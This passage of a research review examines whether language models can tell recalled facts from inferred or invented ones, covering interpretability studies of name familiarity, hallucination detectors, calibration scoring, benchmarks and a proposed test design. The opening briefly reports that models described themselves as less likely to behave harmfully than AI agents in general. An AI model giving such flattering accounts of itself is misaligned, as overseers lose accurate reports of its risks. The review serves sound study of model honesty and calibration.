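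These tests concern behaviour, so applying them to explanations of architecture or internal methods goes beyond what they tested. Still, they fit the same pattern, because the models described what is typical of AI assistants and presented it as a description of themselves. The one consistent effect of naming the model as the subject was more flattering answers. Models predicted rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

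## Whether recall and invention differ inside the model

A model's statements about itself are poor evidence of what it knows, but researchers can examine its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. A model can label the source of a claim accurately only if these numbers differ between claims it learned about a product and claims it assembled from similar products. People seem to have a similar signal. Sloan (2025), in *knowledge and memory*, asks why a programmer would not make up plausible Ruby commands, as Claude had done. Sloan checked his own memory and found no trace of having learned the invented commands, although he can't say when or where he learned most of the real ones.

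Language models have an internal signal for whether a name is familiar, but there is much weaker evidence that they have one for whether they have stored a particular fact. Most of the studies below test short facts about people, places and companies, so applying their findings to explanations of mechanisms extrapolates beyond what they tested.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for signs that a name was familiar inside the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2 and inside Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into separate features, to find features that were active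 on only one of the two groups.

Some features distinguished known from unknown names across all four types of name. One was active on "Yellow Submarine" and another on "Turquoise Submarine", a song the Beatles never recorded. When Ferrando and colleagues artificially strengthened the unknown-name feature, Gemma 2 2B declined to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. When they strengthened the known-name feature, the model invented facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the larger models.

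The unknown-name feature also interferes with recall. Models use a mechanism called attention to carry information from one part of a text to another, and some components use it to fetch facts associated with a name. Strengthening the feature made these components draw less information from the name.

However, the model's answers about its own knowledge did not follow the signal closely. When asked "Are you sure you know" a given player or film, Gemma 2 2B leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. Changing the features shifted these answers only slightly.

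Lindsey and colleagues found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default whenever a user addresses the assistant. Features for familiar names suppress that group, which lets the model answer. The model therefore says that Michael Jordan plays basketball but declines to name a sport for Michael Batkin, an unknown person. When the researchers strengthened the features for known answers, the model named an apparently random sport for Batkin. The changes had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, and some had no effect, so the researchers believe they have found only part of the mechanism.

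### A familiar name and a missing fact

This arrangement fails when the model recognizes a name but lacks the fact. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named a famous paper on image recognition that other people wrote. When asked about a less famous researcher, it replied that it could not name a paper with confidence. The features for familiar names were weakly active on Karpathy's name, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined that question too. Recognizing Karpathy's name had apparently been enough to make the model answer.

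*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) reports a larger test that separates the two kinds of knowledge more clearly. It studied four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The questions concerned athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names for each type. Brzezinka measured how concentrated the activations were before the model began its answer.

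The results are in AUROC, which here is the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen famous name as more familiar than a randomly chosen invented one. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect. The detector scored between 0.95 and 1.00 in every model. It distinguished famous names from obscure real ones equally well, so it was not just detecting that invented names look odd.

The smallest model recognized famous names about as well as the largest but knew far less about them. Each model answered a question about each of the 42 famous athletes five times. Under strict grading, the smallest model got all five answers right for none of the athletes, and the largest did so for 19. The small models often identified the person and then invented achievements, such as a world title for the footballer Robert Lewandowski. Telling right answers from wrong ones among the famous athletes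 was much harder. One detector reached 0.93 on the largest model, but Brzezinka calls this figure only suggestive because results varied so much between models and grading rules.

The models barely used the signal. Two thirds of their 2,520 answers about athletes concerned obscure or invented people, yet the models refused only twice and hedged once.

Ferrando and colleagues found a feature related to individual questions. In an older 2-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma, it was more active before wrong answers than before right ones, with an AUROC of 0.73. It was also active on news text about things not yet known, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation. An AUROC of 0.73 is high enough to be useful for ranking answers by risk, but using the feature to label individual claims as right or wrong would produce many errors.

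A product's name is often familiar to a model even when its inner workings are not. The training data probably includes a great deal about the iPhone 12 mini, but much of Apple's calibration documentation is not public, as Rahman and colleagues noted in their study of repair advice. If product names work as people's names do, the familiar name would switch off the model's default of declining to answer, and nothing would switch it back on for the missing detail. The model would then answer with what is typical of phones. This is an inference, since none of these experiments included questions about the inner workings of products.

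The name of an obscure product, such as the invented backup program Larkvault, may not always trigger the default, because current models sometimes claim to recognize names that belong to nobody. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to know a specific person for 14–20% of invented names. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so for about 5%, but when a name closely resembled a public figure's, it matched the name to that figure 66% of the time. This is helpful if the user has misspelled the name. With products, however, a model could similarly attribute a well-known program's details to a little-known one with a similar name.

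### Wrong answers that form like right ones

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model's internal signals show whether it is drawing on stored knowledge, not whether its answer is true. A model might wrongly say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two names often appear together in its training text, so the error comes from a real association. If the model says that Brenda Johnston, about whom it knows nothing, was born in Portland, the answer has little to do with her name.

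The researchers sorted errors into these two types as follows:

1. They had LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete 12,293 statements about a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth, and marked each answer right or wrong.
2. They ran each statement again with attention to the person's name blocked, so that the model could not carry information from the name to the place where it produces the answer.
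3. They measured how much the probabilities of the possible next tokens changed. A large change means that the answer depended heavily on the name.
4. They took the average change for correct answers as a threshold. A wrong answer with a larger change was an "associated hallucination", and any other wrong answer was an "unassociated hallucination".

LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones. Its errors were much more likely to rest on a real association when the person was well known. For the group with the fewest Wikipedia page views, 1% of answers were associated hallucinations and 94% were unassociated. For the group with the most, the figures were 14% and 34%.

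Associated hallucinations resembled correct answers inside the model. Both depended on the same components, and in both the model concentrated its probability on a few answers. In unassociated hallucinations, the person's name had less influence, so the internal states for different people stayed similar and the model spread its probability over more answers.

Cheang and colleagues then tested how well several detectors could tell each type of error from correct answers. These are the AUROC scores for LLaMA-3-8B:

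| What the detector used | Associated hallucinations | Unassociated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Internal state at the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Internal state at the end of the statement | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| The person's popularity | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Every detector did well on unassociated hallucinations. On associated ones, the detectors that used internal signals did a little better than chance, and the other two did no better than chance. The pattern was the same for Mistral-7B. Asking each question five times and comparing the answers also worked better for unassociated hallucinations (0.84) than for associated ones (0.62).

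The same difference appeared when the researchers trained the models to refuse questions. They trained each model to refuse 1,000 questions it had got wrong and to keep its answers to 1,000 it had got right, then tested it on new questions.

| LLaMA-3-8B trained to refuse | Refused: unassociated | Refused: associated | Refused: previously correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassociated hallucinations | 82% | 28% | 29.5% |
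| Associated hallucinations | 23.5% | 33% | not stated |

In the first row, the model refused questions that had led to associated hallucinations about as often as questions it had previously answered correctly. The training had taught it to recognize missing knowledge, and judging by its refusals, it treated a strong but misleading association as knowledge.

Part of the contrast follows from the method, which sorts errors into two groups by blocking attention to the name. Attention was therefore bound to matter more for one group. However, disturbing the internal states directly, which played no part in the sorting, gave the same pattern. The threshold is also somewhat arbitrary, because an error counts as unassociated even if it depended on the name only slightly less than the average correct answer did.

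### Why typical features may look like recall

The implications of these results for products have to be inferred. A question about how "the backup program Larkvault" detects changed files contains both a product's name and its type. The model may associate "backup program" with comparing hashes much as it associates Obama with Chicago. If it follows this association, it retrieves stored knowledge and gives the result a high probability, as it would when recalling a fact. In a sense it is recalling something, but about backup programs in general, and only the wording of the answer makes it a claim about Larkvault.

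A detector that responds to the use of stored knowledge could therefore label the claim about hashes "recalled". The claim that Larkvault's blocks are 4 MB might be easier to catch, because the model would probably spread its probability over several plausible sizes.

A variation on the blocking experiment might separate these cases. Researchers could block attention to "Larkvault" while leaving "backup program" visible. If the claim about hashes remained just as probable, the name contributed little, and "inferred" would be the right label. If the claim that Larkvault keeps old versions became much less probable, that would be evidence for "recalled". The test would not work for facts that are both recalled and typical, because they would remain probable without the name. A drop in probability could also come from a hint in the name rather than knowledge of the product. "Vault" suggests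 security, so blocking it might make a claim about encryption less probable even if the model had never read about Larkvault.

### Questions that are easy to fill in

Models are also more likely to invent some kinds of fact than others. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the difference may come from how a model represents the relation between a subject and the answer, such as the relation between a company and its chief executive or a product and its maker.

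A model represents each subject and each answer as a long list of numbers. For some relations, a single rule turns the list for any subject into something close to the list for its answer:

> *ô* = *W s* + *b*

Here *s* is the representation of the subject, such as a product, and *ô* is the predicted representation of the answer, such as the product's maker. The table of numbers *W* and the list of numbers *b* are the same for every subject in the relation. The better this rule predicts answers, the more linear the relation is. Lu and colleagues fitted the rule on three quarters of a set of real pairs and tested it on the rest. Their score measures how much closer in direction the prediction is to the true answer's representation than the subject's representation is.

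In the examples, the relation between a product and its maker scored 0.92 for linearity, while the one between a company and its chief executive scored 0.62. A highly linear rule produces an output for any input, so even when the model knows nothing about a product, the rule will still point to the region where the model represents companies. When asked who developed the iISO flash shoe, a mount for attaching a flash to a camera, the model answered Nike, probably because the word "shoe" pointed to the wrong part of that region.

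To test whether linearity predicts invention, Lu and colleagues wrote 200 questions about fictional subjects for each of 15 relations. Declining to answer counted as correct, and any definite answer counted as a hallucination. In each of four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, hallucination was more common for more linear relations, with correlations from 0.58 to 0.84. The pattern also appeared in two larger Mistral models, with correlations of 0.90 at 24 billion parameters and 0.58 at 123 billion.

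Linearity also predicted the kind of error. On questions about real subjects, wrong answers about highly linear relations were more often plausible, such as a real company that hadn't made the product. With less linear relations, models more often made up something that doesn't exist, such as a chief executive called Golan Vekstein for a fictional company called Dalete Systems. When models answered questions about real subjects, they were also right more often if the relation was highly linear. The structure that helps a model produce true answers may also make false ones easier to produce.

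The evidence is correlational, and each correlation rests on only 15 relations. Relations also differ in how many likely answers they have, so a country is easier to guess than a father's name. Lu and colleagues found that linearity still had predictive value after they controlled for simple measures of this, but could not fully separate the two.

They did not study relations such as "backup program to method of detecting changes". Only a few methods are common, so this relation may resemble "product to maker" more than "company to chief executive". If it does, models would tend to answer questions about mechanisms even when they don't know the product, and their wrong answers would be real methods that other programs use.

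### Errors that survive rephrasing

Kim and colleagues, who audited how papers define hallucination, sort errors by what happens when they ask the question again in other words. Their test needs no access to the model's internals. They used two sets of general-knowledge questions and two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each question had up to 30 paraphrases, which the researchers combined with different instructions and different amounts of randomness in choosing tokens. A question that the model first got wrong then received one of three labels:

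- **Semantic illusion:** at least one version produces the correct answer. The name comes from psychology, where people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark often answer "two", although they know that it was Noah's ark.
- **Expressed uncertainty:** no version produces the correct answer, but in at least one the model admits doubt.
- **Confabulation:** every version produces a confident wrong answer.

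A confabulation in this sense suggests that the model lacks the fact or cannot retrieve it. The label depends on which paraphrases the researchers try, and one more could always change it from confabulation to semantic illusion, but about ten paraphrases gave fairly stable labels.

Giving the models permission to express doubt changed the results sharply.

| Instructions | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
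|---|---|---|---|
| Ask only for an answer | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| Include a version that allows "I don't know" | 4% | 64% | 32% |

For most of the questions whose answers had looked like confabulations, the models could express uncertainty when the instructions invited it. A single expression of uncertainty is enough to change the label, so the table doesn't show that the models would express it reliably. It does suggest that answer-only instructions hide uncertainty that a label could show.

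Kim and colleagues then re-evaluated 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. The seven that use some measure of uncertainty missed an average of 34% of confabulations when the instructions asked only for an answer. When the instructions allowed "I don't know", these methods missed half of the remaining confabulations, although individual methods differed widely. They corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected but only 4% of the confabulations. Methods that bring in outside information corrected about 20% of confabulations, which suggests that they often failed to supply the missing fact.

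Among the seven uncertainty methods, those that read the model's internal states were the best at finding confabulations. Methods that rely on the model's own words were the worst at this, because confabulations can't be recognized from their wording, though these methods were the best at finding expressed uncertainty. The comparison between groups is rough because only four of the seven methods measure internal states, and some of those also use other signals.

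This result may not conflict with the poor scores that Cheang and colleagues found for associated hallucinations, because the two studies divide errors differently. However a question is phrased, a model can repeat an invented birthplace for an unknown person or a deep-seated false belief about a famous one, but only the invented birthplace is easy to detect internally. Internal signals may succeed on confabulations mainly because they detect errors of that kind. Testing this would require classifying the same answers under both studies' schemes.

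### How much internal detectors add

Studies differ on how well detectors can tell true answers from false ones using a model's internal states. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports that a simple detector can do this in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. *PARALLAX* (2026) tested a wider range of detectors and found that several published ones scored close to chance. Two methods, DRIFT and SAPLMA, did better, each averaging about 0.88 on one benchmark across twelve models.

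DRIFT scored only 0.73 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Misconceptions are strong associations, so the work on associated hallucinations gives reason to expect a lower score there, although the benchmarks also differ in other ways.

A detector can also score well while adding little to what the output already shows. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) tested this partly on technical identifiers, which resemble the guessed details in the Larkvault example. They gave two models the name and description of a cyberattack technique or software weakness and asked for its code from a standard catalogue. An answer counted as wrong if it contained a code that isn't in the catalogue.

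The researchers first built a detector from everything available outside the model's activations: the question, the answer, the token probabilities and the agreement between repeated answers. Adding the activations raised its AUROC by no more than about 0.004. There was little room for improvement, because for one model a detector using only the code scored 0.98. The same invented codes could appear in both the training and test data, so a detector could do well by learning which codes were false, and it didn't have to detect real codes that belonged to a different weakness. On multiple-choice questions, activations added more, between 0.03 and 0.06 in the main comparison.

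*PARALLAX* found that token probabilities barely distinguish wrong answers from right ones, with scores of 0.51 and 0.54 on two benchmarks. This doesn't contradict Li and colleagues' result, because they combined probabilities with several other kinds of information. A developer who wants only a confidence label may therefore get most of the achievable accuracy without reading internal states. It is unclear whether this also holds for source labels, because these detectors learned to predict errors, not where a claim came from.

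### Earlier evidence and larger models

The idea that models partly know what they know goes back at least to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). The paper measured two probabilities in Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. P(True) is the probability a model gives that a proposed answer is correct, after seeing that answer. P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the probability a model gives that it will answer a question correctly, without seeing any particular answer.

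The larger models could often tell their right answers from their wrong ones, and this ability improved with size. For P(IK), the researchers trained models on questions whose outcomes were already known. Models trained on trivia questions could partly predict which mathematics and programming problems they would solve, but their probabilities were poorly calibrated on those tasks. P(IK) also rose when the researchers supplied a document containing the answer.

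These results support confidence labels more than source labels. P(True) concerns whether a statement is correct, and in this experiment the model had no way to tell its own text from text supplied by someone else. P(IK) is closer to self-knowledge, but a model could score well on it by learning which questions are hard for everyone. Kadavath and colleagues checked this with two models of similar ability but different training text. Each predicted its own success somewhat better than the other's, so part of the signal was specific to the model.

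This is consistent with the later findings. A model can rank its answers better than chance across a mixed set of questions because the set includes many easy facts and many that the model doesn't know. It can still fail on the minority of errors that rest on strong associations. If typical features behave like those associations, most confabulated mechanisms would fall into that minority.

Most of the models in the experiments on internal states have 12 billion parameters or fewer, far below the largest models in use, partly because outside researchers cannot inspect the activations of commercial models. Calderon and colleagues found that larger models store more facts, so they should have fewer gaps to fill. It is less clear whether they are better at recognizing the remaining gaps. Familiarity was already easy to detect in the smallest Polish model, so larger models have little room to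 improve on it. The signal for whether a particular fact is present is harder to detect, and few experiments have tested it in large models.

The best comparison with leading models concerns their behaviour rather than their factual knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar detected no gain in self-description from model size. The leading models predicted the smaller models' behaviour about as well as they predicted their own, which suggests that any improvement was in predicting AI assistants in general.

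## How to measure labels on claims

Researchers can test a model's labels without examining its internals, by comparing the labels with an answer key. A key for confidence labels has to show which claims are true, while a key for source labels has to show how the model came by each claim, which is much harder to find out. Both tests begin by splitting an explanation into single claims.

### Splitting and checking an explanation

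Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, score open-ended answers claim by claim. Their benchmark, BeQu, asks a model for everything it knows about a subject and works as follows:

1. The model lists its knowledge as triples, which are statements with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Larkvault – encrypts – files". Its instructions are to return an empty list if it doesn't know the subject.
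2. The researchers collect reference texts on the subject, consisting of its Wikipedia article and up to 20 web pages.
3. For each triple, a search program finds the ten most relevant passages in these texts.
4. A judge model decides whether the passages support the triple, contradict it or leave the question open.
5. Precision is the share of the model's triples that the passages support. Recall is the share of facts in the reference texts that the model's triples cover.

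Scoring models on precision alone would favour those that return little. GPT-5 Nano had the highest precision of the 20 models tested, 92.8%, but its recall was only 8.9%. Claude Opus 4.6 returned nothing for 90 of 500 subjects at low reasoning effort and for 15 at high effort. With the higher effort, its recall rose from 17.2% to 30.6%, while its precision fell from 85.3% to 76.9%.

BeQu has the model write triples directly. Earlier methods, such as FActScore, divide ordinary prose into single claims afterwards, so the share of true claims depends on how finely they divide it. The answer about Larkvault, the invented backup program, contains six claims, of which three are true. But one of the false claims, that it finds changes by comparing hashes of file blocks, could be divided into three false claims: that it cuts files into blocks, hashes each block, and compares the hashes. The share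 of true claims would then drop from 50% to 37.5% for the same answer.

Triples suit facts such as a birthplace better than they suit mechanisms, which often involve conditions and a sequence of steps. "If the index is missing, Larkvault scans every file" means something different without its first half. A triple also has no place for a label. If a model writes that programs of this kind normally encrypt before upload, a poor splitter may reduce this to "Larkvault encrypts files", removing the wording that a test of labels should measure.

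Claims about minor products are even harder to check. BeQu accepts only subjects with a Wikipedia article of at least 2,000 characters and at least ten entries in Wikidata, a public database of facts. Even for these subjects, the reference texts are incomplete. Giordano and Razniewski estimate that 20 web pages contain 55% of the information in 50 pages and 41% of the information in 200. A true statement that appears only on the missing pages lowers precision as much as a false one.

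A judge using Larkvault's two reviews and forum thread would find support for two of the six claims and leave four undecided, including the true one about encryption. This kind of check measures whether public text supports a claim, not whether the claim is true.

The judge also makes mistakes. BeQu's judge agreed with people on 80% of 200 sampled decisions. When Giordano and Razniewski gave it facts from the Wikipedia articles, it found support for 91.5% of them. When they replaced the object of each fact with one belonging to another subject, it found support for only 2.2%. These swapped facts are probably easier to reject than a confabulated mechanism, which resembles what a similar product's documentation would contain.

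### Scoring confidence labels

Two common measures summarize how well the claims' stated confidences *p* match their verdicts *y* (1 if true, 0 if false).

Calibration error compares stated confidence with the share of claims that are true. The researcher sorts claims into groups with similar confidence, such as 0.9 to 1, and takes the gap between average confidence and the share of true claims in each group. The calibration error is the average gap, with larger groups counting for more:

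> calibration error = Σ (group's share of all claims) × |average confidence − share true|

The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average squared distance between confidence and truth:

> Brier score = average of (*p* − *y*)²

Zero is the best possible value for both. The table shows scores for three ways of labelling the Larkvault answer, in which claims 1, 2 and 4 are true. The calibration errors are calculated with ten groups of equal width.

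| Confidence in claims 1 to 6 | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 for every claim | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 for every claim | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.6, 0.8, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

In the top row, each true claim adds (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025 to the Brier total and each false one adds 0.95² = 0.9025. The total is 2.715, an average of about 0.45 over the six claims. In the bottom row, the total is 0.455 and the average is about 0.08.

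The middle row has perfect calibration because half of the claims are true, but its labels don't help a reader identify which half. The bottom row is far more useful, yet its calibration error is worse. That error also depends on the grouping, falling from 0.20 to 0.10 with two groups instead of ten. The Brier score accounts for both calibration and the ability to separate true claims from false ones. If a claim has a chance *q* of being true, the expected penalty for stating *p* is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. Because a model gains nothing on average by exaggerating or understating its confidence, developers can also use the score as a training reward.

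Nearly four fifths of the penalty in the bottom row comes from the 0.6 on claim 3, about hashes. That estimate is still exactly right if 60% of similar programs compare hashes, even though Larkvault doesn't. To check whether 0.6 labels are accurate, a researcher needs roughly 90 independent claims marked 0.6, enough to measure the share that are true to within about ten percentage points. Claims about the same product are seldom independent, so in practice this means about 90 products. For a related reason, BeQu picks a subject at random and then one of its triples, which prevents the longest answers from dominating the score.

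None of this measures whether source labels are correct. If the model kept the confidence figures in the bottom row but reversed the correct labels, marking claims 1 and 2 "inferred" and claims 3 and 4 "recalled", its Brier score would still be 0.08.

### What the AA-Omniscience hallucination rate measures

The most prominent published scores of this kind avoid both splitting and labels by asking for one short fact at a time. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, introduced a benchmark of 6,000 specialist questions in six fields, including software engineering. A typical question asks which type of error JavaScript produces when a program tries to delete a particular property. Models have no documents or tools and are told to answer only if confident.

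A grading model sorts the responses into correct (*c*), partially correct (*p*), incorrect (*i*) and not attempted (*a*). For a question whose answer is 24.8, "25" is partially correct. Two of the resulting measures are:

> hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)
>
> net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right. Because it leaves out correct answers, it does not show how often the model's answers are wrong. The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, the same penalty as a confidence threshold of 0.5 in the scheme that Kalai and colleagues propose.

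In October 2026 the firm replaced the questions with a harder set of 3,000. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort has the highest net score, 67, and the highest accuracy, 79%. Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%.

The table uses published figures to compare the current leader with Claude 4.5 Haiku, which Jackson and colleagues describe as having little knowledge but relatively high reliability. The calculations are approximate because the published figures are rounded, and the two models answered different sets of questions.

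| | Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025 questions) | Claude Fable 5.2 (v1.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, out of all questions | 16% | 79% |
| Incorrect, out of all questions | about 22% | about 12% |
| Hallucination rate | 26% | about 57% |
| Correct, out of all correct and incorrect answers | about 42% | about 87% |

Haiku's hallucination rate is less than half of Fable's, but more than half of Haiku's definite answers were wrong. Its rate is low because it declined many of the questions it could not answer. Fable could answer all but about a fifth of its questions, and it guessed on more than half of that fifth.

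A model can therefore get a low hallucination rate while answering very few questions correctly. An earlier version of Artificial Analysis' page lists a rate of 1% for MiniCPM5-1B, another very small model, which probably declined nearly everything. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero and a net score of zero, and that net score would have placed it fourth of 36 models in the original test. This is partly why the rate is more informative next to accuracy. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* counts the two separately in the firm's overall index and gives accuracy twice the weight.

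The rate does help detect changes that barely affect accuracy. In September 2026, before the new questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for its predecessor, with only a modest gain in accuracy. Most of the improvement must have come from the newer model declining questions, or answering them partially, where its predecessor would have answered wrongly.

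Applying the AA-Omniscience results to explanations of mechanisms requires extrapolation. The benchmark's questions were selected to be hard for leading models, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary questions. The grading also ignores labels. A model that wrote "probably 24.8, judging by similar fuels" would get the same mark as one that stated 24.8 flatly. The benchmark measures whether models decline to answer when they should, but declining is only one option for a model that has incomplete information about the product it is explaining.

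### Labels in words

Models often express confidence in phrases such as "fairly certain", which a researcher has to convert into numbers to calculate a Brier score. The obvious number to use is the percentage of answers containing the phrase that are correct. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (Liu, Zong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this percentage stays the same from one set of questions to another. The study used seven models, including GPT-4o, and seven sets of questions on subjects including medicine, law and arithmetic.

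Within a single set, a phrase's accuracy on the training questions predicted its accuracy on the test questions fairly well, with an average calibration error of 8.2%. The error rose to 17.7% when the researchers applied the accuracies from one set to another. Asking the models directly for a percentage gave an average error of 16.6%, and for six of the seven models this worked better than reusing phrase accuracies from another set.

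The ranking of phrases by accuracy also changed between question sets. If answers marked "fairly certain" were more reliable than those marked with another phrase on one set, they often weren't on the next. The average rank correlation between sets was 0.21, where 1 would mean an identical order. A phrase's accuracy followed the model's overall accuracy on each set, so answers with the same phrase were correct less often on harder questions. Models with higher accuracy used phrases more consistently, so current models may do better. But a table of each phrase's accuracy on general-knowledge questions could still mislead when applied to the inner workings of products, which are probably harder for a model than most quiz questions.

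Counting hedges cannot replace scoring them, because some hedges do not qualify any particular claim. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) distinguishes genuine markers of uncertainty, which limit a claim or point to its evidence, from "performed hesitancy", which only sounds uncertain. For example, "Some studies suggest that sleep loss may impair memory" contains genuine markers, while a remark that the subject is complex, if not attached to a particular claim, would be performed hesitancy.

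Bakhshi compared 75 argumentative essays by four language models with 75 by human experts and 75 by other people. The models' essays contained 0.114 markers of performed hesitancy (empty qualifications) per sentence, about twice the rate in either human group. They contained 0.242 genuine qualifications per sentence, compared with 0.283 in the experts' essays and 0.182 in the non-experts'.

A language model could annotate the essays in this study, but Bakhshi did not systematically check such annotations against human ones. The prompts also asked the models to "engage honestly with uncertainty", an instruction the human writers did not have. Bakhshi believes this reduced performed hesitancy, but it could equally have encouraged it. Explanations of products are also a different kind of writing from these essays. Even so, a test that counted every cautious phrase would give a model credit for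 opening with a remark that backup software varies and then stating the block size as fact.

Grading hedged answers with another model creates a further problem. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" to 2,000 answers to factual questions, without changing what the answers claimed. Five judge models then compared each answer with a reference answer and marked it right or wrong.

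For correct answers originally written by GPT-4, the judge GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of the plain versions but only 73.7% of the hedged ones. The small model Llama-3-8B accepted 95.0% of the plain versions and 47.8% of the hedged ones. GPT-4-turbo accepted slightly more of the hedged versions (88.5%) than the plain ones (86.5%). People marking a sample of 100 answers were almost equally accurate on plain answers (87.3%) and hedged ones (87.0%).

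The bias can reverse a comparison between models. When Llama-3-70B judged plain answers from GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo, it chose GPT-4o's 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added expressions of uncertainty to GPT-4o's answers, Llama-3-70B chose them only 22.8% of the time.

All five judges are old, and the larger ones were generally less affected, so newer judges may be fairer. The agreement figures for BeQu's 2026 judge don't show whether this is true, because BeQu's triples contain no hedges. Anyone who scores labelled explanations with a current judge can repeat the test by adding and removing hedges in a sample of claims and counting how many verdicts change.

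As a simple precaution, we propose storing each label separately and showing the judge only the bare claim. This works for "Larkvault probably compares hashes", because removing "probably" leaves the claim intact. It fails for "programs of this kind normally encrypt before upload", which is a claim about a group of products. If the splitter turns that into a claim about Larkvault, the judge will mark a claim the model did not make.

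### Finding out where a claim came from

Researchers can investigate the origin of a claim in several ways, each of which misses something.

If a developer has published all of a model's training text, researchers can search it for the product's name and read the passages that mention it. For Larkvault, they would find the reviews and the forum thread, and could rule out that the model recalled the block size. A search can miss statements that use different wording, another language or the product's former name. Finding a statement doesn't prove that the model recalled it, since the model may not have stored the fact or may be unable to retrieve it. If a review had mentioned that Larkvault encrypts files, the model could still have arrived at the claim from its knowledge of other backup programs.

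Researchers can invent products, write documentation for them and train a model further on these documents, so that they know which facts about the products the model was trained on and how often. If the documentation describes an unusual mechanism, a model that states it correctly has almost certainly recalled it, since inference would lead to the typical one. However, facts added late, in a small batch of similar documents, may leave a clearer trace in the model than facts scattered through the original training text, so the model might label them more accurately than it labels facts about real products.

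Asking about invented products takes less work because it requires no extra training. The model cannot have learned anything about them, so "recalled" is always the wrong label. BeQu includes 100 invented subjects, such as the Valdora Strait and an underground railway in Dresden, for which the right response is an empty list. All three models that Giordano and Razniewski tested failed on some of them.

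| Model | Invented subjects described | Statements made |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22 of 100 | 213 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 43 of 100 | 1,944 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 91 of 100 | 617 |

Llama described twice as many invented subjects as DeepSeek but made a third as many statements, so their ranking depends on whether a researcher counts subjects or statements. Some of the statements may also be reasonable inferences from a name, such as placing an international airport of Andorra in Andorra. An invented subject may also become real later, as could happen with the iPhone 19 Pro, one of the 100 subjects.

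Questions about invented products can test whether a model labels claims "recalled" when it shouldn't, but not whether it uses the label when it should, so a model that never used it would pass. They also don't cover what may be the more common problem, when a product is familiar to the model but the detail in question is not. Questions about changes made to real products after the model's training ended, like the library updates that Ashik and colleagues used, come closer to testing this.

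Repeated sampling means asking the same question several times and comparing the answers. It requires no special products or access. A guessed block size might be 4 MB in one answer and 1 MB in the next, whereas a recalled fact should vary less. But a model can also give the same typical mechanism each time, and Cheang and colleagues found that this method works much less well on errors that rest on strong associations. Repeated sampling can therefore help identify guesses, but it separates recall from inference poorly.

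Changing the product's name might work better. A researcher could ask a model 20 times how the backup program Larkvault works, and 20 times how a backup program with an invented name works. If the claim about hashes appears 17 times for Larkvault and 16 times for the invented program, the name "Larkvault" contributed little and the claim is probably inferred. If a claim appears 18 times for Larkvault and twice for the other, the model has probably learned something about Larkvault. As with blocking the model's attention to the name, hints in a name can mislead, so the researcher would need several invented names. Facts that the model recalls but that are also typical of backup programs would look inferred.

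### A test that crosses labels with origins

The following design, also a proposal, combines these methods to test whether source labels carry information that confidence labels do not.

1. Invent 200 products of familiar kinds, such as backup programs and dishwashers. For each mechanism in a product, toss a coin to decide whether it is typical or unusual.
2. Write documentation that describes half of each product's mechanisms and leaves out the rest.
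3. Take two copies of a model. Train one on the documents for products 1 to 100 and the other on those for products 101 to 200.
4. Ask both copies to explain all 200 products, marking each claim "recalled", "inferred" or "guessed" and giving a confidence figure.
5. Split the answers into claims and record the origin of each one.

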